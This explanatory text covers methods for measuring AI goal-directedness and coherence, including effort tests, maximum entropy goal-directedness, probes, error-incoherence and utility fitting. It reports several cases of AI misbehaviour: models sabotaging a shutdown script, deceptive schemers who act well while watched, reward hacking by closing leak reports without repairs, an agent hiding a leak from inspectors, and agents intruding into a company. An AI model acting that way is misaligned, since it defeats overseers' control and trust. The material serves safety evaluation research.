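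The agent also has to understand how the subtasks fit together, because otherwise a low score may reflect poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always understood this. But on the three tasks that involved dividing blocks into two towers, all the models needed a hint that their first guess might not be the best. Arguably, looking for a better answer without a hint is part of being goal-directed.

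A model that gets a full score on one task may still not use its full ability on others. Several models scored fully on Cognitive Effort but not on the other tasks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that evaluators would ideally use hundreds of tasks across tens of domains, but all of their own tasks involve stacking blocks. They still interpret the stable ranking as a sign that goal-directedness is a somewhat task-independent property of a model.

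More recent evidence makes it less likely that models put the same effort into every task. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that more capable models tend to avoid tedious tasks more strongly, even when the tasks require equally long outputs, and put more effort into other tasks. When 20 models could write essays on any topic, the more capable models tended to write longer essays, although the correlation was modest (0.43) and could have been due to chance. Measuring the same block ten times is very tedious, so a model that does it carelessly may work much harder on something else.

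All eight models are also old, and none of them was a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out long working before it answers. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. There seems to be no published replication with newer reasoning models, so the 2025 scores may not describe current systems.

The closest recent figures come from Proactivity-Gym, a set of agent tasks described in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026). Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 61.7 to 62.7 on a check of whether they gathered evidence properly. They were better at producing correct, well-grounded content than at finishing everything the task required; GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 67.0 for content and 34.9 for completion. These results resemble the skimped measurements of 2025, but they could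 equally reflect a lack of ability, because the same skills were not tested in isolation.

### Goal-directedness as better prediction

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify their prediction-based definition with *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better than guessing an observer can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that the agent has a particular goal.

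In their simplest example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and then moves left or right. The observer supposes that the mouse wants the cheese but doesn't assume that it is good at getting it. The observer therefore considers a family of predictions, in which a number β sets how reliably the mouse chooses the better action. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes towards the cheese more often. Each prediction is the most random policy among those that get the cheese equally often, so that the observer assumes as little else as possible.

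The observer then picks the β that best predicts the mouse's actual behaviour and compares this prediction with a guess that every action is equally likely:

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | x) − log(1/n))]

Here π_β(a | x) is the predicted probability that the mouse takes action a when it smells x, and n is the number of available actions. The sum runs over all the decisions.

If the mouse moves towards the cheese 90% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.9 and the other move 0.1. With logarithms to base 2, this prediction scores 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.47 on average. A fifty-fifty guess scores −1, so the difference is 0.53 *bits*, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figure of 0.19 for a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time equals 0.28 bits.

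| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

These numbers measure the evidence that the mouse is heading for the cheese rather than moving at random. After 20 choices by the 90% mouse, an observer would typically have about 10.6 bits of evidence, enough to turn even odds into about 1,500 to 1. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so an evaluator can't directly compare scores from a short task and a long one.

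Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, which is sensible because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. An agent also scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so when the maze has no cheese, every route scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this zero doesn't show the mouse lacks the goal, since no route does better than another.

A mouse that moves away from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits. MacDermott and colleagues point out that reliable avoidance is as unlikely to be an accident as reliable pursuit. Giving the score a minus sign when the agent does worse than random would distinguish the two.

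MEG doesn't separate effort from ability. If a mouse has a poor sense of smell and can find the right direction only 60% of the time, it gets 0.03 bits even when it tries as hard as it can. Under the method of Everitt and colleagues, an evaluator would first test the mouse's sense of smell, find that 60% is the best it can do, and give it a score of 1. MEG is better for finding out whether the mouse's movements reveal a goal, while testing its abilities first is better for finding out whether it is slacking.

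MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent walks to a goal square next to a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made more of the agent's moves random, MEG fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. MEG for the stated goal also fell in this test, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because success on an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal.

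When they instead let a program search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, MEG stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the broader goal that had produced it. This is a practical example of Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about whether a mouse wants this cheese or any cheese.

The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the evaluator considers. If the possible goals include "produce exactly these actions", every agent that never varies its behaviour gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. Evaluators should instead look for goals about the text's effects, which are much harder to model. They also need to be able to run different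 policies in the same environment, so a log of past behaviour isn't enough. The calculation may be impractical for large environments.

Goal-directedness is also harder to measure when other agents are present. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that can see each other's moves. When one turns away from the cheese, the other must decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, an observer has to work out what it thinks about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

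### Looking inside an agent in a maze

Arghal and colleagues combine tests of behaviour with measurements of what happens inside the model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, to move through grids to a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. They used 300 grids, from 7 to 15 squares wide and from completely open to maze-like, and ran the model ten times on each.

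The experiment used "low" reasoning effort because the model otherwise failed to finish on large, dense grids. In open grids, all of the model's steps were on a shortest path, but in the most maze-like grids only 67% were. This drop alone doesn't show that the model was less goal-directed in mazes, since mazes are also harder to solve.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model was relying on accidental features of a grid by reflecting each grid, rotating it by 90 degrees, or swapping its rows and columns. They also swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. The measured differences were also small, so the tests are unlikely to have missed a large effect.

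The model was easier to distract with a key. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal on every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, so the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of its mistaken steps in these grids were towards the key. In another set of grids, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

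Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many games. Their prompt may have contributed, since it explained how keys and doors work and stressed the need to get the key before opening a door. The model sometimes spent steps on something that didn't help it reach its assigned goal. Scoring only whether it reached the goal would hardly have revealed these wasted steps, because it still did so in 99% of the runs with a useless key and no door.

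They then asked whether the model's mistakes came from a wrong picture of the grid. They trained *probes*, small programs for reading information from a model's internal activity, to reconstruct the grid square by square. The better kind of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It was poor at finding walls, but it usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. Even in the largest grids, these placements were off by less than two squares on average.

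This gave Arghal and colleagues a map of how the model might have represented the grid. They calculated the best steps on this map and compared them with the steps the model took. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

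That conclusion is plausible, but the 58% is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. In an open area, two of the four possible steps often lead towards the goal, so even a map with the goal in the wrong place would make some mistakes look correct by chance. The share was only 37% in the most maze-like grids, where chance helps less. Overall, the decoded maps also explained fewer of the model's steps than the real grid did. When Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the maps explained more steps than the real grid, but allowing more positions makes a match easier. A comparison with scrambled maps would show how much of the 58% is due to chance.

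The probes also recovered some of the model's plans. A probe could predict the model's next step from its activity before reasoning 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. After reasoning, this rose to 66.5%, while the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the model had shifted from representing the grid's layout to choosing its next step.

Finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test whether it did, Arghal and colleagues copied in internal activity from a run where the agent or goal was somewhere else. Copying it into one layer at a time never changed the chosen step in 456 attempts, but copying it into all layers at once always did. The choice evidently depended on information spread across many layers, and the probes had not located a single place that controlled it.

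Even with access to the model's internal activity, it was hard to separate goal-directedness from ability. Arghal and colleagues had also planned to test grids with hidden areas, but the model kept retracing its steps and walking towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more powerful model from OpenAI, did the same. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this behaviour came from a lack of ability, so they left these grids out of the study.

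### Steady effort and a steady aim

All these tests measure pursuit of a goal that the evaluator names or at least includes among the candidates. In the formula from Everitt and colleagues, R is an input. An agent asked to build the tallest possible tower in the morning and the lowest possible tower in the afternoon would score 1 on both tasks if it measured every block carefully each time, even though the two goals are opposites.

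An agent can work steadily toward whatever goal the prompt sets. Most developers would be happy with this, since they want an agent to do the job they give it. Models ranked similarly across the four block tasks, which suggests that a model that works hard for one assigned goal will work relatively hard for another. The similar ranking doesn't show whether a model has any goal of its own that carries over between tasks.

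An agent can also have a consistent goal but put uneven effort into different tasks. Suppose an agent always wants to finish as quickly as possible. It will do well on a task where a quick answer is enough and badly on one that needs 20 readings of each block. This one goal explains both results, but an evaluator who looked only at the scores might call the agent unreliable.

An agent's aims can also change during a single task. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues study *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. They note that the change can be gradual and hard to see in behaviour. An agent might work just as hard at the end of a task as at the start, but towards a slightly different goal, so to detect drift an evaluator has to keep checking its actions against the original goal.

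The water company's agent could get full marks for effort on both jobs without pursuing the same aim in each. To test for a shared aim, the evaluator has to pick something that matters in both jobs, such as the chlorine leak, and compare what the agent will give up to prevent it in each.

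## Measuring whether failures repeat or vary between runs

Two agents can have the same average result but fail in different ways. Everitt and colleagues average the heights of an agent's towers over many runs, so an agent that builds a 16.6 cm tower every time gets the same score as one that builds 17.3 cm on half its runs and 15.9 cm on the rest. To tell these agents apart, an evaluator has to give each one the same task many times and look at how much the results vary.

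Suppose the water company asks its agent for the same maintenance plan 30 times, and half the plans leave out the worn valve. Anyone who compares a few plans will notice the omission. If all 30 leave it out, comparing them won't help, and the company may suspect that the agent is aiming at something else, such as a low repair bill.

### The hot mess theory

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He pointed to humans, who appear to be the most intelligent species on Earth but keep changing their goals and sabotaging themselves. Many arguments about AI risk assume instead that a very intelligent system would pursue a single goal relentlessly.

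Sohl-Dickstein then surveyed 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people, including one of those four, sorted the list by intelligence, and six others sorted it by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. He explained coherence to the raters in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

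In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this held for living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models. Raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence, which suggests that they understood the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein raises this problem himself and calls the survey a pilot. He adds that people may rate a clever animal as incoherent because they can't follow its reasons, so it might be just as coherent as a simpler one.

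A commenter on RobertM's LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), which critiques Sohl-Dickstein's later work, argues that the three explanations don't describe one property. Anything with a simple goal rates highly under the first two, so a thermostat rates above Google. The third is about whether an entity's parts work against each other, and an agent with many complicated goals could rate highly under it.

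Incoherent agents can also be dangerous. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reads its argument as assuming that an agent can harm another only if it is more coherent than the other, and calls that version obviously wrong. A supermarket chain may be much less coherent than a corner shop and still put it out of business. Sohl-Dickstein's account allows for this. He suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 80% to 40%, effective capability still rises from 8 to 40.

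### Splitting the error in two

In a footnote to the 2023 post, Sohl-Dickstein restated his theory in terms of *bias* and *variance*. Bias is the distance between a system's average result and the target, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Three years later, he and his co-authors turned this into a measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a system's average squared error on a task into two parts:

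error = bias² + variance

They then add up each part over a set of questions and report the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

The ratio ranges from 0, when every run makes the same errors, to 1, when the average result is exactly right. Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times, but Hägele and colleagues keep the model fixed and vary the random choice of words in its output. On exam questions, they also vary the examples in the prompt.

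For coding tasks, they use *unit tests*, small automatic checks of whether a program works. A passed test counts as 1 and a failed test as 0, and the target is 1 on every test. Suppose a task has ten unit tests, and two models each pass six on average.

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the same six tests on every run | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test on 60% of runs | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

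The steady model averages 1 on six tests and 0 on the other four, where it misses the target by a full point. Averaged over all ten tests, its squared bias is 0.4, and its variance is 0. The erratic model averages 0.6 on every test, 0.4 short of the target, so its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The erratic model scores below 1, even though it has no fixed pattern of failure, because its average result falls short of the target and that shortfall counts as bias. A model whose result on each test was decided by a fair coin toss would score 0.5.

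### Comparing models of different accuracy

It is no coincidence that the erratic model has both a pass rate and an error-incoherence of 0.6. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p. Its average result is p, which is 1 − p short of the target, so its squared bias is (1 − p)². Its variance is p(1 − p). The ratio is therefore

variance / error = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single pass/fail item under squared error, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If a model improves from passing every test in 60% of runs to 90%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, even though its results have become steadier, with variance falling from 0.24 to 0.09.

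When pass rates differ between tests, error-incoherence is the average pass rate, with each test weighted by how often the model fails it. It is the probability that the model would pass if someone picked one of its failures at random and ran that test again. This is useful for deciding whether to retry a failed task, but it is a poor guide to how erratic a model is overall.

Error-incoherence can also make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a model always fails four tests out of ten and passes each of the other six 90% of the time. It fails 46% of tests on average and has an error-incoherence of 0.12. If its developer fixes the four constant failures, so that the model passes each of the ten tests 90% of the time, its average failure rate falls to 10% but its error-incoherence rises to 0.90.

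For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a different measure of error, based on the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, report that the study's metric sometimes gives results opposite to standard intuition. The logarithm can produce odd figures. When a model names a single option on each run and its most common answer is right, nearly all of its error counts as variance by this measure. For example, if a model names the right option on 16 of 30 runs and the same wrong option on the other 14, its error-incoherence is about 0.99 by the logarithmic measure and 0.53 by squared error. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with both measures, so the choice mainly affects how high the figures are.

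When two models differ in accuracy, an evaluator should therefore report each model's bias and variance separately, along with the ratio. Comparing models at equal accuracy is even better.

### What the experiments found

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. Developers have since released much more capable models. The researchers took at least 30 samples per question because that was enough for estimates averaged over a whole benchmark to stabilise, though perhaps not for estimates on individual questions.

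| Task | What the model does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science | The correct option |
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on general knowledge | The correct option |
| SWE-bench | Fixes problems in real software | Passing every unit test |
| Safety questions | States how it would react to, for example, being disconnected | The answer labelled as safe |
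| Synthetic optimiser | Moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface | The lowest point |

The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that took a model longer reasoning or more actions on average. Hägele and colleagues found this on every task. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

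The models were also less accurate on the questions that took longer. If a model had the same chance of success on every question in a group, its error-incoherence under squared error would equal its pass rate, so lower accuracy would have reduced it. The rise in error-incoherence therefore isn't a simple by-product of falling accuracy. But difficulty could still explain it in other ways, because harder questions might produce a wider range of mistakes.

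To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared shorter and longer runs on the same question. They split the runs on each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and the runs on each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. This is the fairest comparison in the study because it keeps the question the same and accuracy roughly fixed.

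When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every run. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set of safety questions, so it isn't typical.

Hägele and colleagues also removed the answer options from these questions and let the models reply freely. They used a program to convert each reply into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and measured how much the lists varied. Replies generally varied more when the models reasoned for longer. This measure doesn't give an error-incoherence figure, because without a target there is no bias to measure. Some of the variation could also come from different wordings of the same view.

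The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the study's largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest questions.

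Models of different sizes differ in accuracy, so the problem with pass rates affects this comparison. A larger model that gets more hard questions right may have higher error-incoherence without being more erratic. Graham and colleagues report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same raw data.

The fall on easy questions might also have a simple cause. When a model gets nearly everything right, a larger share of its remaining errors may be ones that repeat from run to run. Some of these could be mistakes in the answer key. Hägele and colleagues assume the key has no mistakes, but if it had the wrong answer to a question, a model that answered correctly every time would count as consistently wrong.

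For the synthetic optimiser, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the error. They conclude that these models learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

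The models always chose their most probable next symbol, so the variance here came from different starting points, unlike in the other experiments. An evaluator should be careful about combining this result with those from repeated runs of the same question.

Hägele and colleagues also tried two ways of making errors more consistent. One was to raise the *reasoning budget*, which lets a model think for longer before it answers. This improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between runs that happened to be short and those that happened to be long.

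The other was to average several answers to the same question. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its probabilities over groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. For example, if a model has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.06 and the error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.27. Averaging works for exam questions but is often impractical for agents, because they can't average away an action they have already taken, such as deleting a customer's records.

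### Why long reasoning and varied errors go together

Hägele and colleagues didn't test what causes the link with length, but they suggest that small random differences accumulate as a model reasons or acts, unless something corrects them. For example, an agent that misreads a file on its third step may spend the next fifty steps solving the wrong problem.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that longer runs may end in a wider range of answers because of the questions rather than the model. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support more of them. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't rule out this explanation.

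Uncertainty could also produce the link between longer reasoning and error-incoherence. Being unsure on a particular run may lead a model to reason for longer and then settle on almost any answer. The results for reasoning budgets fit this explanation fairly well. If length itself made answers vary more, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence, but they slightly reduced it for most models. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct their mistakes, so longer reasoning could still add some error-incoherence while better correction removes more.

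A model can repeat the same mistake in every run. If it has learned a wrong formula, it will get the same wrong answer every time, however hard the question is. A commenter under RobertM's critique calls the finding trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes are variance. But long tasks could have mostly exposed repeated mistakes, which is not what Hägele and colleagues found.

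Whatever the cause, if a model reasons about a question for much longer than usual, it is worth rerunning the question before relying on the answer.

### From varied errors to conclusions about goals

Hägele and colleagues make the bold prediction from these results that future AI systems will cause something like industrial accidents through unpredictable behaviour, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a blog post about the study, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

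RobertM objects that the study's team uses "incoherence" in a narrow technical sense and then draws conclusions that depend on its ordinary meaning. In a reply, the team accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". The current version of the study uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein also apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post and revised it, but defended the study.

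The conclusion goes well beyond the tasks, because how models get things wrong is only loosely connected to what they might be pursuing. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a high bias, but it probably has a misconception rather than a goal of its own. RobertM makes this point about the small models in the synthetic experiment, whose bias came from a lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues deal with the problem by testing an agent's abilities separately, but measuring error-incoherence involves no such step.

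RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, and he asks why that should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue goals against his interests. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would be a much better situation, because any wrong goal the model pursued would probably differ between runs and change over time.

His reply works if the wrong behaviour is spread evenly over the test tasks, but it might not be. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks. On 9,990 of them it makes random slips and succeeds 99% of the time. On the other ten it can hide a leak from inspectors, and it does so on every run. Its error-incoherence is still 0.90, because the random slips far outnumber the concealed leaks. An evaluator who looked only at this figure would conclude that the agent mostly makes accidental errors, and would miss the ten tasks where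 it always conceals the leak.

A related dispute concerns *deceptive schemers*, AI systems that behave well under observation so they can pursue a different goal later. RobertM accuses Hägele and colleagues of assuming that such systems won't exist. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer's failures count as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that nobody wanted. RobertM also argues that schemers would look friendly and incoherent for as long as anyone was measuring them. Sohl-Dickstein is right about the definition of bias, but a test can only detect a schemer's bias if it includes a situation in which the schemer acts on its real goal.

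Varied behaviour can also serve a fixed goal. Another commenter under RobertM's critique points out that the best strategy in many games is to act at random. Similarly, a burglar might choose a different street every night to avoid the police. An evaluator who records the street will find a lot of variance, even though recording whether a burglary took place would give the same result every night. Whether a consistent goal shows up as bias therefore depends on which outcome the evaluator records.

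David Johnston, who also commented on the critique, partly defends the study. Some people fear that advanced AI systems will become generally capable before they acquire the right goals. Johnston argues that such a system would usually fail consistently, because it would be able to achieve its goals and would have little reason to act at random. If so, varied failures are some evidence against this fear. He thinks the evidence should be described as "extremely weak", but he welcomes having a way to study the question at all.

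Sohl-Dickstein trusts the results more. He argues that trends in small models have often held in much larger ones, and that such measurements predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. He accepts that the relationship between error-incoherence and model size is complex, so he bases his prediction mainly on task length. He expects more capable models to take on longer tasks, which produce less consistent errors.

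Sohl-Dickstein's prediction assumes that future models will find long tasks as hard as the 2025 models did. A task that takes one model hours of uncertain work may be routine for its successor. On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than the smaller ones. Developers will probably keep giving their best models tasks near the limit of what those models can do, where the prediction is more plausible, but a model could do serious harm on a task it finds easy.

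Hägele and colleagues themselves raise the most important limit on their conclusion. They divide bias into two kinds: the average difference between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the difference between what its training rewarded and what its developers wanted. They believe the second kind played no meaningful part in their tasks, which had clear targets. They worry that it would come to dominate if the training goal were badly specified, because greater capability would reduce the variance and the first kind of bias but leave the flaw in the goal.

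For example, the water company might train its agent by rewarding it for every leak report it closes. A weak agent might close some reports by mistake. A strong one could learn to close all of them without repairing anything, and would do so more reliably as it became more capable. The prediction that AI systems won't pursue wrong goals consistently therefore applies only to goals that nobody trained them to have. For this reason, Hägele and colleagues recommend more research on badly specified training goals.

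Agents can already sustain a harmful course of action for days, as OpenAI's agents did in their July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### When different answers are not errors

Graham and colleagues point out that variation between runs can come from ambiguity or indifference rather than a fault in the model. If a question has two reasonable readings, a model may choose one on some runs and the other on the rest. If the model has no preference between two answers, it may pick either.

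Graham and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave reasoning models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that most of this resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. Graham and colleagues conclude that different runs probably interpreted an unclear instruction differently.

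To exclude both causes as far as possible, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either involved high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times and let it answer in its own words. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. If a model consistently replied that it had no preference, that counted as a single position.

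They measure the spread of positions by their *entropy*:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers that take position k, and the logarithm is natural. If all 20 answers take the same position, H is 0. If they split ten to ten, H is 0.69. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of positions, which is 1 for unanimous answers and 2 for the even split. A split of 19 to 1 gives about 1.2.

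Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged an entropy of only 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, they took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim that this proves the models coherent. They suggest that ambiguity or indifference may explain part of the incoherence other researchers have reported. Their questions are short, so the results don't contradict the finding that errors become less consistent on long tasks.

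The same test exposed serious contradictions in models that researchers had trained on narrow sets of bad examples to study misbehaviour. Their entropies were 0.10 to 0.85 higher. One had learned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while GPT-4.1, the model it was built from, took the same position every time.

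Another model had learned harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Because it often identified itself as Hitler, earlier researchers reported that it had adopted his persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about itself. The model seems to bring up Hitler in almost any context rather than consistently play his part.

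Researchers usually report how often such a model gives a harmful answer. A rate of 40% could come from a model with stable bad aims that it sometimes hides, or from one whose persona changes from run to run. Graham and colleagues' measure helps distinguish the two. But the two least coherent models also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics, so general damage from the training may explain some of their contradictions. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored normal coherence in the two models Graham and colleagues tried it on.

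Unlike error-incoherence, this measure doesn't need a correct answer, so an evaluator can use it for questions about values or identity. But it can't detect a consistent fault. A model that gave the same dangerous medical advice on all 20 runs would have an entropy of 0, the most coherent score possible.

Indifference is hardest to rule out when a test forces a model to choose between two outcomes, because a model with no preference must still pick one.

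## Testing choices between pairs of outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose between receiving $3,000 and a car. It answered "A" whichever of the two was option A. When they changed the sum to $10,000 or $1,000, its answer no longer depended on the label. An evaluator who had asked about the $3,000 only once would have recorded a preference that depended on which option came first. Evaluators who use forced choices therefore ask each question many times and vary features that shouldn't affect the answer.

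### Collecting the choices

The evaluator starts with a list of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues used 500, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. It helps to state what is already true in each case, because a model might otherwise assume, for example, that doctors can already cure cancer, and so may put little value on an outcome in which they can.

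Fifty outcomes make 1,225 pairs, few enough to ask a model about all of them, but 500 outcomes make 124,750. Mazeika and colleagues tested each model on 8,965 of these pairs. They started with a random selection, then concentrated on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in the model's ranking and on outcomes that had rarely come up, because those answers were the most informative about the ranking.

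The evaluator asks each question in a fresh conversation, so the model can't see its earlier answers. The evaluator asks about every chosen pair equally often in both orders, using several wordings and changing the labels from run to run. Mazeika and colleagues collected ten answers in each order.

Evaluators should also record refusals. Suppose a model declines to choose on 90 runs out of 100 and picks x on eight of the other ten. An evaluator who drops the refusals will report an 80% preference for x, based on only 10 runs. A refusal may also mark a gap in the model's preferences. Prompts that accept only "A" or "B" hide such gaps, so some questions are worth repeating with "no preference" as a third option.

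The evaluator then takes the majority choice for each pair and looks for cycles among sets of three outcomes. The coin-flipper would produce a cycle in a quarter of these triples, so a cycle rate means little unless it is compared with that figure.

### Fitting one score per outcome

A cycle count covers only three outcomes at a time. To test whether one ranking explains all the choices, the evaluator can fit a *random utility model*, in which each outcome has one fixed score and inconsistent choices are due to noise.

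The simplest is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If θ_x is the score of outcome x, then

P(x ≻ y) = exp(θ_x) / (exp(θ_x) + exp(θ_y))

Suppose an apple scores 1.1 and a pear scores 0. Since exp(1.1) is about 3 and exp(0) is 1, the model should choose the apple 75% of the time. Adding the same amount to both scores would not change this percentage.

Mazeika and colleagues use a *Thurstonian model*, in which an outcome's score varies from one choice to the next. The scores of outcome x follow a bell curve with mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x, and

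P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the bottom of the fraction is 1, and x wins 84% of the time. Doubling both standard deviations reduces this to 69%. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this one lets some outcomes be noisier than others. An AI might value $10 about the same on every run, while the value it gives a popular domain name varies more.

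A program adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible. A model with hundreds of adjustable scores can match a lot of data by luck, so the evaluator holds back some pairs and checks whether the scores predict them. For example, suppose a system chooses apple over pear 75% of the time and pear over quince 75% of the time, so the odds are 3 to 1 in both cases. The odds multiply in the Bradley–Terry model, so the system should choose apple over quince at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. A single set of scores explains the system's choices well if the observed figure is 88%, but poorly if it is 55%.

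### The case that models have value systems

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 23 models released before 2025. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, produced fewer cycles, and in the largest models under 1% of triples were cyclic. A single set of fitted scores also described the choices of more capable models better. The accuracy of a model's fitted scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.76 with its MMLU score.

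| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs where the scores picked the right winner | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average share of answers for the favoured outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |

(Random answers reach 58.7% because 20 coin tosses seldom split ten to ten.)

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in LLMs "in a meaningful sense". They reject the view that the models merely repeat scattered biases from their training data.

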